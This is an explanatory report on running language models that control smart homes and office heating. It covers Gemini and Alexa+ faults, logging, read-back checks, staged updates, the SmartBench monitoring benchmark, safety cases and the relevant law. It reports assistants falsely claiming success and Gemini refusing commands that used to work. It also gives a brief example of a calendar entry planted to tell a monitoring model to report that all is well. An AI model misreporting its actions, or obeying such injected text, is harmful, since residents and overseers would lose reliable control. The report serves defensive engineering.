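Google began offering Gemini for Home in October 2025. At the launch, Google's Anish Kattukaran admitted to customers that "we haven't always gotten it right". Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions* reports that some early users found Gemini less helpful than the old Assistant. Google released fixes that November. Complaints about older, unfixed faults continued into August 2026, according to TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out*.

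By 18 September, Google had said it had fixed the watch fault. Some drivers then found that Gemini in Android Auto, Google's software for car displays, refused commands that had worked for months. Horne (2026), in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, quotes one refusal, which said that Gemini "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving." A refusal is less dangerous than a false report of success, because the driver knows that the garage door, for example, is still open.

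Keverenge (2026), in *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs*, reports that some routines later failed to run after an alarm and some lights with non-English names didn't respond to voice commands. In early October, users couldn't change the colour of lights from several manufacturers. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you*, reports that the app's colour selector and stored routines failed too, so the language model probably didn't cause the fault. Google soon released a fix.

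The October and November updates improved Google Home. Google stopped its speakers from apologising for misunderstanding commands that nobody had given, and fixed a fault that set the alarm volume to zero (Schenck, 2026, *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs*). In November, Gemini began asking which device a user meant when several matched. The same update reduced refusals and fixed rare cases in which Gemini hadn't actually set a sleep timer (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*). Google then finished rolling out faster responses to common commands. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) describes an owner who had put off the change, expecting it to go badly, and was impressed by how quickly the lights responded.

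There is less evidence on Alexa+. *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that Amazon expanded the assistant's smart home features in July. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), a German writer complains that lights responded slowly, Alexa+ confused rooms, and it once tried to turn up the heating when asked to set a lamp's brightness. The writer went back to the old Alexa after a week.

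None of these accounts gives a failure rate. If 40 people post about a fault, the number affected could be 40 or 40,000. Horne's article includes a poll in which 29% of 598 votes went to "Too chatty and unreliable", but readers chose whether to vote, and the question covered everything Gemini does in a car. Google announced in March that common commands were up to 40% faster, but that is a best case and measures speed rather than how often the commands work. An owner who wants the failure rate for a particular building has to measure it there.

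### What to record for each action

A good log lets someone reconstruct an action without asking the model what happened. This invented record is for a heater plugged into a smart plug:

```
request       "turn off the bedroom heater", watch, resident A, 22:31:05
model         exact version; instructions v14; tool list v6
prompt        full text, including device states
proposed      bedroom_heater_plug, power, off
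validator     ACCEPT, rules v9
sent          command 5512, 22:31:07
device reply  "off", 22:31:07
read-back     1,980 W at 22:31:37    MISMATCH
model reply   "The bedroom heater is off."
correction    resident unplugged the heater, 22:36
```

The plug reported that it was off, but its power meter shows that the heater was still running. The contacts in the plug's switch have probably stuck together. Other faults leave gaps in different places:

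| What the log shows | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The model reported success but proposed no command | The model or its instructions |
| The validator accepted a command, but the hub never sent it | The software between the validator and the device |
| The hub sent the command, but the device didn't reply | The network or the device's battery |
| The device reported success, but a sensor shows no change | The device's moving parts, or the sensor |

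Fixed code should write the log, because the model's own account may be wrong. The log must include requests that led to no command. Without them, the watch fault might have left no trace. For a stored rule, each entry should give the rule's version and who or what last changed it. The last change could have come from another program, because since November Google has offered early-access tools that let people's own AI agents create and update automations.

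The owner of a commercial assistant may not be able to see the prompt or the proposed command, but a local hub can still record when each device changed and what the sensors measured. If a request involves a camera, the log should link to the picture instead of storing a copy, so that the log doesn't keep the picture past its deletion date.

### Four measures and an alarm threshold

| Measure | Calculation | What a change may mean |
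|---|---|---|
| Rejected commands | Rejected ÷ proposed | A rise may follow a new model or a renamed device. A fall to zero may mean the validator has stopped checking. |
| Fallback time | Minutes on fallback ÷ minutes in service | Slow replies, a poor connection or a failing sensor |
| False success reports | Success replies that a sensor contradicted ÷ success replies that a sensor could check | Lost commands or stuck devices |
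| User reversals | Actions that someone undid within ten minutes ÷ all the model's actions | Misunderstood requests |

Each error rate should be calculated using only the replies that could be checked. Suppose an assistant reports success 1,500 times in a month, sensors can check 300 of those replies, and their readings contradict three. The measured rate of false reports is 1% (3 of 300), not 0.2% (3 of 1,500).

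To set an alarm threshold, the owner needs to know what an ordinary week looks like. Suppose the model carries out 350 actions a week, and residents reversed 2% of them during the trial. The owner can then expect seven reversals a week. If they are independent, the chance of exactly k reversals is approximately:

P(k) = 7ᵏ × e⁻⁷ / k!

Adding up the chances for 15 or more gives 0.6%. An alarm at 15 would therefore go off without cause about once in 175 weeks, while real changes would trigger it much sooner:

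| True reversal rate | Expected reversals a week | Chance of an alarm each week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 0.6% |
| 4% | 14 | 43% |
| 6% | 21 | 93% |

Reversals come in clusters, for example when a child plays with the lights, so the owner should compare the threshold with the weekly counts from the trial. Residents who give up on the assistant also stop reversing its actions, so a drop in total requests deserves as much attention as a rise in reversals.

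False success reports should be much rarer. If the normal rate is one in 1,000 and sensors can check all 350 replies in a week, chance alone would produce three false reports in about 0.6% of weeks. A household that made five checkable requests a day from a watch would have passed that threshold on the first day of the September fault.

Weekly counts are enough for lights and comfort settings, but if the front door is still unlocked after the assistant has reported locking it, the system should alert a resident at once.

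### Catching a false success report

Read-back means checking a device's state, or a separate sensor, after a command to see whether the action happened. This became easier for Google Home users in October, when the platform gained access to live power readings from compatible Matter smart plugs.

For the bedroom heater, fixed code could wait 30 seconds after the "off" command and then check that the power has fallen below 5 W. If it hasn't, the code can safely send the command once more. If the second attempt fails too, the code should tell the resident that the heater is still on. Until the reading arrives, the assistant should say only that it has sent the command.

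A slower action needs a longer wait. The expected change has to be clearly larger than the sensor's error, for example twice as large:

waiting time = 2 × sensor error ÷ expected rate of change

If a heater warms a room by 0.25 °C a minute and each thermometer reading can be off by 0.3 °C in either direction, the software should wait at least 2.4 minutes before checking whether the heater is working, because error alone could make two readings differ by 0.6 °C. Underfloor heating may need an hour.

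Even a working sensor can give the wrong impression:

| Command | Separate check | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off a heater | Power reading | The heater's own thermostat has paused it, so the reading is already near zero |
| Lock the front door | Bolt position | The bolt is out, but the door is ajar |
| Open a ventilation damper | Carbon dioxide level | People have left the room, so the level falls anyway |
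| Warm a room | Room temperature | Sunshine warms the room while the heating stays off |

In the first case, if the command got lost at 22:31 while the heater was paused, the check would pass and the heater would restart at 22:40 with everyone asleep. The software should therefore keep checking the power for at least one full heating cycle. For the door, it needs a second sensor on the frame that detects whether the door is closed.

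Read-back also fails when the reading isn't independent of the command. Some hubs may update their stored copy of a device's state as soon as they send a command. If the software reads that copy, it finds only the command it just sent. The software should accept only a reading that the sensor took after the command, and record a missing reading as "unknown" rather than as success.

### When earlier tests stop applying

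A test result applies only to the combination of model, software, devices and rooms that was tested, and any of these can change without the owner noticing. On 2 March 2026, Google changed "turn off the kitchen" so that it affects only lights. Someone who had relied on the phrase to turn off a coffee machine too would now leave it on. The same update used manufacturers' data to recognise more devices as lamps, so that "turn on the lights" would also turn on a lamp called "Table Glow". A similar change could cause "turn off the lights" to turn off a reptile's heat lamp.

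Google published both changes in its release notes, but an owner can't tell from those notes what is running at home on a given day. Google warns that some features take time to reach everyone and that the notes, which it writes with Gemini's help, may need corrections.

Changes to a device's firmware, the software inside it, can be hard to spot. If an update renames a fan's "medium" setting to "2", the validator will reject every command that uses the old name, and the rejection rate will rise. But if an update changes the unit of a heater's timer, old commands may still pass the range check and set the wrong time. The hub should record each device's firmware version every day. If the version changes on a heater or lock, the hub should block commands to that device until someone has tested it.

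A room's use can change while the software stays the same. When a study becomes a nursery, the old temperature limits may be unsafe for the baby, and the logs will show no error. The owner should review the hazard analysis whenever someone moves in, a room gets a new purpose or a tenancy changes.

### Updating the model without losing the old one

To avoid surprises, the owner can treat each update as a new system that has to earn its place:

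1. Pin the version. The software requests one exact model version, never "latest", and the owner saves it with the matching instructions, tool list and validator rules.
2. Repeat the tests. The new version takes the full test set without access to devices, and the tester compares it with the old one request by request. A model that improves from 94 to 95 passes out of 100 may still have three new failures, and one of them could unlock a door.
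3. Release in stages. The new version first controls only low-risk devices in a few rooms.
4. Roll back if necessary. The owner decides in advance which results will bring back the old version, and who can order it.

The first stage has to last long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a building has 200 rooms with ten commands a day in each, and the new version mishandles one command in 500. A week in five rooms covers 350 commands, so the chance of meeting the fault at least once is:

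1 − (1 − 1/500)³⁵⁰ ≈ 50%

A second week, in 20 rooms, raises the total to 1,750 commands and the chance to 97%. Going straight from five rooms to all 200 would therefore be risky.

Rolling back the model alone may not be enough. Automation rules the new version wrote will keep running, and stored commands may use names that don't exist in the old version. The owner should restore the whole saved set, cancel commands still waiting to run and check the new rules. Rehearsing the rollback before the first update is worthwhile because some devices can't return to older firmware.

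Security fixes are an exception to the slow schedule. If an update fixes a flaw that lets strangers open a lock, waiting three weeks is dangerous. The owner can install the update immediately and block the model's access to the lock until the tests are done.

Providers may not let the owner choose the model. Google warns on its help page that after a home switches to Gemini, its compatible devices and any added later "always use Gemini". An owner who can't pin a model version can still run a short daily test on dummy devices. If the results change suddenly, the owner can move control of anything important from the model to the fallback controller.

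### SmartBench and the language model as monitor

A language model could read the whole home's data and notice trouble that nobody wrote a rule for. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 13 models and 4,400 samples, half normal and half abnormal. Of these, 2,000 showed the states of 62 devices at one moment. The other 2,400 were histories of 20 to 4,732 events, such as a tap turning on or a resident leaving. The researchers made the abnormal samples by editing normal ones.

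Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 66.1% of the single moments correctly. For histories, the paper's abstract gives 57.8%, but its detailed results imply about 59.5%. Guessing would score 50% on either task. Overall accuracy also hides a large difference between models that miss problems and models that raise false alarms:

| Model | Single moment: missed / false alarms | History: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
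| GPT-5 | 31.1% / 5.5% | 51.2% / 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% / 29.7% | 20.2% / 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.4% / 47.2% | 9.0% / 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.0% / 41.8% | 41.0% / 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% / 7.4% | 48.7% / 43.8% |

"Missed" is the share of abnormal samples that the model called normal, and "false alarms" is the share of normal samples that it flagged. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the fewest problems in histories, but only because it flagged almost everything. GPT-5 had a low rate of false alarms for single moments, perhaps partly because it also wrote some of the normal samples in the test.

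As with camera clips, real problems are rare, so most alarms would be false, even from GPT-5. With hourly checks and the same error rates, GPT-5 would raise about 1.3 false alarms a day and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about ten. If one check in 1,000 coincided with a real problem, GPT-5 would raise about 80 false alarms for each problem it found. Software could reduce the number of alarms by suppressing repeats.

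The models were also poor at finding the cause. Zou and colleagues compared the devices a model blamed with the devices actually at fault:

score = devices in both lists ÷ devices in either list

A model that flags the tap, the fridge and a lamp when only the tap is at fault scores one third. The best average score was 0.491 for single moments and 0.365 for histories. Worked examples in the prompt improved detection, but Zou and colleagues tested this on only 100 samples.

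Long histories are also expensive to check. Even after the researchers removed repetitive events, GPT-5 used about 42,000 tokens for each of 50 long samples. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, so hourly checks of that size would cost about $2 a day.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. The dataset is public, so an owner can test a current model on it before deciding, looking mainly at the false alarm rate on normal samples. Ideally, the test would also include several weeks of the building's own data.

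### Fixed alarms and conventional detectors

Detecting the two abnormal samples that Zou and colleagues print in full doesn't require a language model. In one, a heater and an air conditioner run in the same living room, which a one-line rule can detect. In the other, a kitchen tap stays on for almost three hours, which a timer would catch sooner.

A conventional anomaly detector needs no rule for each problem. One common type, an autoencoder, is a small program that learns to compress normal sensor data and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar patterns well and strange ones badly, so the software raises an alarm when the rebuilding error is unusually large:

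error = Σ (actual reading − rebuilt reading)²

Zou and colleagues describe such detectors as effective but say they rarely provide next steps for the user. They didn't test these detectors on SmartBench, so their results can't show whether a language model detects more.

| Monitor | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed alarm | Known dangers, such as a heater without airflow | Misses anything without a rule |
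| Conventional detector | Gradual changes and unfamiliar patterns | Flags harmless novelty, such as a house full of guests |
| Language model | Explaining an alarm in plain words | Many false alarms and wrong causes in SmartBench |

It is sensible to use fixed alarms for dangerous cases and a conventional detector for slow changes, such as a refrigerator that draws a little more power each week. A language model can then explain the alarms and suggest which to investigate first. It should not be able to cancel an alarm or operate a device, because the log it reads may contain untrusted text, such as a calendar entry with an instruction to report that all is well. If the monitoring model is a copy of the controlling model, it is also likely to make the same mistakes.

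The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. To test it, the owner can send a weekly command to a dummy plug that always reports success but never changes its power reading. If no alert reaches a person's phone within a few minutes, the monitor needs repair before anyone relies on it again.

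## Assembling the safety case and meeting the law

Someone has to judge whether the tests, validator, fallback and logs together make a system fit to run. A safety case gives the reasons for that judgement in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In England, those responsible for residential towers must now write one about fire and structural failure.

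A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the model cannot silence the ventilation alarm". Evidence is something another person can check, such as the record of a test in which an engineer tried to silence the alarm from the model's account. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the argument is that the alarm rejects commands from that account and the model has no other way to reach the equipment. If the model could also reach the equipment through a maintenance program, the test record would still be accurate but would no longer support the claim.

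A safety case can also make a system seem safer than it is. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had weakened the work on the safety case. A useful safety case therefore records doubts about the system's safety as carefully as test results.

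### A safety case for one office

Take an invented office with 40 rooms, a gas boiler, air conditioning and mechanical ventilation. From 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., a language model in the cloud chooses a target temperature for each room every 15 minutes. A validator accepts only targets from 18 to 26 °C, and a fixed schedule runs the building at night and whenever the model fails. The main claim is:

> Nobody in this office faces an unacceptable risk of injury or illness from the model's control of room temperatures, whatever temperatures it requests.

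The last four words matter most, because they mean that the case doesn't depend on the model making good choices. The claim holds only under these operating conditions:

- The occupants are adults doing office work, and nobody sleeps or receives care there.
- The model's account can change room targets and nothing else.
- Each room has two working temperature sensors that agree to within 1.5 °C.
- The boiler's service is up to date.
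- The outdoor temperature is between −10 and 35 °C, the range for which engineers sized the equipment.

Six smaller claims support the main one:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No target outside 18–26 °C takes effect | Tests with values just outside the range, wrong units and missing fields; the room controllers also refuse such values | A technician could widen the range during a repair |
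| Any permitted target is tolerable for the people there | A review by an occupational health adviser; a limit of 2 °C on changes in half an hour | A worker may be ill or pregnant, and 26 °C feels hotter in humid air |
| The room's real temperature follows its target | Yearly sensor checks against a reference thermometer; an alert when two sensors disagree | Both sensors could be wrong in the same way |
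| The model cannot affect ventilation alarms or boiler safety controls | Wiring and network diagrams; failed attempts to change them from the model's account | A contractor could later connect the two networks |
| The boiler stays safe if every room calls for heat all day | The boiler's certificate and service record; a supervised day at full demand | The cut-out could fail between services |
| Heating and cooling continue without the model | Deliberate failures, including one overnight in winter | Nobody has tested the fallback at −10 °C |

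The owner also has to decide in advance which events reopen the case:

- Someone changes a sensor, room controller, network connection or validator rule.
- The model gets a new tool or permission.
- A room gets a new use, such as a nursery or a clinic.
- An occupied room stays below 16 °C or above 28 °C for an hour.
- An operating condition stops being true, for example because a boiler service is late.
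- Anyone finds a hazard that the case left out.

A new model version is not on this list because the safety argument already assumes that the model could request any temperature at any time. It still needs the usual tests before release, since it may waste energy or annoy people. But if the new version can also write and run programs, it has a new tool, and the owner must check again whether it could reach the alarms.

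### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Suppose the same model had chosen a suitable temperature in 99% of benchmark tasks. If it did equally well in the office, each room would get an unsuitable target about once every 25 hours. Safety engineers set much stricter targets. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For functions that work continuously, they are:

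| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, notes that AI models are typically designed for 80–99% accuracy, far short of such targets. Its example is the Copenhagen Metro, where the doors must meet level 3 and the system that keeps trains apart must meet level 4.

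That comparison is a little unfair, because most wrong answers do no harm. At four decisions an hour, a 1% error rate gives 0.04 errors an hour. If one error in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be 0.00004 dangerous errors an hour, which is still four times the limit for level 1. A benchmark average doesn't measure what share of errors are dangerous.

A score may not apply to different equipment either. Neubauer and colleagues describe a version of GPT-3.5 whose accuracy at diagnosing faults rose from 29.5% to nearly 100% after extra training. It worked on air handling units it hadn't seen, but chillers and another type of ventilation equipment each required separate training.

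Careful development doesn't fill the gap. Engineers reduce the risk of failure in ordinary software by using increasingly strict methods to design and check the code. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that this is inadequate for machine learning because the design determines how a model learns, but not what it learns. Benchmark results still belong in the owner's records as evidence that the model is useful.

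### Resting the case on other parts

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves predictably. The methods used to prove this don't suit AI, so engineers need other arguments. One is to assume that the model will fail and show that other parts of the system prevent harm, as in the Simplex architecture.

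*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes this argument about cars, where the safety case relies on a separate monitor even when the AI gives no sign that it has failed.

IEC 61508 has a rule for this arrangement. Omron (2025), a maker of industrial controls, republishes a summary by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the standard. An ordinary control system doesn't count as safety-related if its designers meet four conditions:

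1. They allow for more than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
2. They show that the system does no worse than the rate they allowed for.
3. They identify every dangerous failure that they could reasonably foresee.
4. They keep the system separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system.

The office can easily meet the first two by assuming the model makes the worst permitted choice every day. The third and fourth take more work because they depend on the hazard analysis and the wiring.

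The drawback of this approach is that if the validator is the only safeguard against the model causing an injury, it becomes a safety-related system and must meet the standard itself. A program on an ordinary office server is unlikely to do so. Physical hazards such as an overheating boiler therefore need their own certified safety devices, and the validator should mainly protect comfort and energy use.

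### The objection that the problem has only moved

The safety case is open to fair criticism because it now depends on a temperature range someone chose, sensors that may be wrong and a list of hazards that may be incomplete.

Sensor errors show the problem most clearly, because the validator approves targets of 18 °C and 26 °C even when the sensor is wrong. If the sensor reads 5 °C too high, the 18 °C target produces a room at 13 °C, below the 16 °C that British guidance gives as the usual minimum for office work. If it reads 5 °C too low, the 26 °C target produces a room at 31 °C.

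A second sensor helps less than it seems to. Suppose each sensor develops a serious error once in ten years, and 5% of those errors also affect its partner, perhaps because both hang on a sunny wall or came from the same faulty batch. The rate of shared errors in one room is:

0.1 per year × 0.05 = 0.005 per year

That is once in 200 years for one room, or once every five years across 40 rooms. The owner could use two different types of sensor on different walls and ask staff to report rooms that feel wrong.

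Or proposes a strict way to count such problems, in which an approval is a failure if the evidence didn't justify it, even if nothing bad happened. If the validator spent a day accepting targets for a room whose second sensor had stopped working, that day would count against the safety case, even if everyone was comfortable.

The chosen temperature range can also be wrong for a building's contents. Many medicines must stay at or below 25 °C, so 26 °C could spoil those in a first-aid room. No test of the validator would reveal this error, because the validator would be working as designed.

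People can still make mistakes in a safety case, but they can find and correct them more easily than mistakes inside a model. An engineer can check a sensor against a better thermometer, and a nurse can notice within a minute that the hazard list omits medicines. Someone who didn't design the system should therefore walk through the building and look for missing hazards before the owner accepts the safety case.

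### What the technical standards require

The published edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, requires engineers to analyse the hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and use development methods strict enough for the resulting safety integrity level. Above level 1, the standard doesn't recommend using AI to correct faults. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* describes this as applying to AI in general, but the entry covers only fault correction, so it doesn't forbid a model from choosing comfort temperatures.

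A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on its general part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The consultancy Gofore, in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), expected the main parts to become official in 2027. IEC's 2025 draft of the software part gives no detailed rules on AI and only refers readers to other guidance.

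The main source of that guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It is a technical report, so it contains advice rather than requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and ordinary safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, as in the office.

TR 5469 also sorts AI into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards and class II with additional methods, but class III has no adequate methods yet. A large language model acting as a safety function would probably be in class III. BSI, the British standards body, has published a draft scope for the new IEC 61508 that includes class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. This planned specification will turn TR 5469's advice into requirements, but its third part, on examples, was still a committee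 draft when ISO/IEC closed comments in April 2026.

**IEC 60730** covers automatic controls in household and similar equipment, and is often more relevant to a thermostat or boiler. It divides control functions into three classes:

| Class | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safety doesn't depend on it | Room thermostat |
| B | Keeps an appliance from becoming unsafe | Door lock on a washing machine |
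| C | Prevents special hazards such as an explosion | Gas burner control |

Software in classes B and C needs protection against faults, such as regular checks of its own memory. The class limits what a certificate can prove, so a class A thermostat's certificate is not evidence that it will protect a frail person from the cold, even if the thermostat is a good product.

**IEC 62443** covers the security of industrial control systems, which IEC 61508 largely leaves to it. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control every connection between zones. In the office, the model's software would be in one zone and the boiler controls in another, with no connection that lets the model send commands to the boiler controls. The series has separate requirements for owners, product suppliers and the service providers who install and maintain systems.

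These standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or insurer requires them. Gofore notes that IEC 61508 isn't harmonised under any EU directive, so following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a product complies.

### CISA's guidance on language models

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators of critical infrastructure. It covers programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems, fire controls and door access.

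The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, because AI can be unreliable and invent information. It places language models mainly in business networks, where they might analyse data exported from the plant, and recommends sending data out to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to the control network.

The office system follows only part of this advice. The model makes no safety decisions, and the building can return to ordinary controls, as CISA recommends. But CISA also advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, and the model changes temperatures without a person approving each change. For AI that changes control logic, CISA suggests safety thresholds or additional sensors that bring in a person when something looks wrong. The office's sensor alerts do this, although a hospital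 or power station would need a stricter design.

The agencies also ask owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job, and to make sure staff can still run the equipment by hand. Owners should give the AI its own identity in the logs so investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

The guidance is a good checklist for larger buildings, although it is voluntary and an ordinary office is not critical infrastructure. The American Hospital Association (2025) recommended the guidance to hospitals for uses that include heating, ventilation and life-safety systems.

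### European Union law

The **AI Act** puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed most of them, as the law firm Cooley explains:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to disclose that a person is dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including some in critical infrastructure |
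| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI safety components in regulated products |

The office system is probably not high-risk. Under the amendment, AI that only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. The system could become high-risk if the model controlled a gas boiler's safety functions, because gas appliances are among the regulated products. The high-risk list also includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Machinery now follows its own regulation for most purposes.

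Different authorities may supervise similar products. If one company makes both the assistant and the general-purpose model behind it, the EU's AI Office supervises the assistant. If an installer builds a heating assistant on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises it.

The **Cyber Resilience Act** covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties, including secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must normally provide updates for at least five years, but many boilers last much longer. Smart locks, security cameras and general-purpose home assistants are listed as important products and face stricter assessment.

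The new **Product Liability Directive** treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it in some circumstances. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. The directive covers injury to an office worker but not damage to property used only for business, so the landlord would need a contract or another legal claim to recover the cost of a ruined boiler.

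### United Kingdom and United States law

Since 29 April 2024, the UK has required makers of consumer connected products to avoid shared default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security problems, and state how long they will provide security updates. Importers and retailers have duties too. The rules set no minimum update period, so a maker can comply by announcing a very short one. They don't cover building automation systems sold only to businesses. Employers have a separate duty to keep indoor workplaces at a reasonable temperature.

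The United States has no equivalent federal law for connected products in general. The Federal Communications Commission created a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for consumer devices that meet security requirements. The programme lost its lead administrator, UL Solutions, in December 2025, before any product carried the label, so a missing label isn't a sign of poor security.

California and Oregon have required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020, such as a unique password for each device. Two newer Californian laws took effect in January 2026. One requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so it has little bearing on faults such as a wrong heating command. The other, which is more relevant to buildings, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused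 the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute the cause of the injury or argue that someone else was at fault.

### Who is responsible

| Party | Main duties | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Secure design, updates and reports of exploited flaws; liability for defects | Whether it is liable when the owner connects a model it never approved |
| Model supplier | EU documentation duties for general-purpose models; promises in its contract | Whether a model in the cloud counts as a component of the heating system |
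| Installer | Correct limits, secure accounts, testing and handover records | When combining products makes it a manufacturer |
| Building owner | Maintenance, safe working conditions and an up-to-date safety case | How far it can rely on a supplier's tests |

Suppose the installer types 36 °C instead of 26 °C as the upper limit in both the validator and the room controllers. Months later, the supplier replaces the model, and the new version requests 36 °C. A worker faints and breaks a wrist. The room controller worked as designed, so its maker has a good defence. The supplier can say it never promised suitable temperatures. The installer made the mistake, but the owner should have noticed it when checking the limits.

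Under the new EU directive, the installer could be liable as a manufacturer if it sold the combined system under its own name or substantially modified an existing product. If the owner connected the model without the device maker's consent, the maker could more easily argue that the model was outside its control. Courts have not yet applied the directive to a case like this.

A contract can settle which company ultimately pays, but under the directive it can't remove a liable company's responsibility to the injured worker. A contract can also prevent some accidents. CISA advises owners to require suppliers to explain what AI their products contain, report signs that it can take inappropriate actions, and let the operator turn off AI features. For this office, the contract should also require notice before the model changes and name the person who checks the temperature limits after each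 change.
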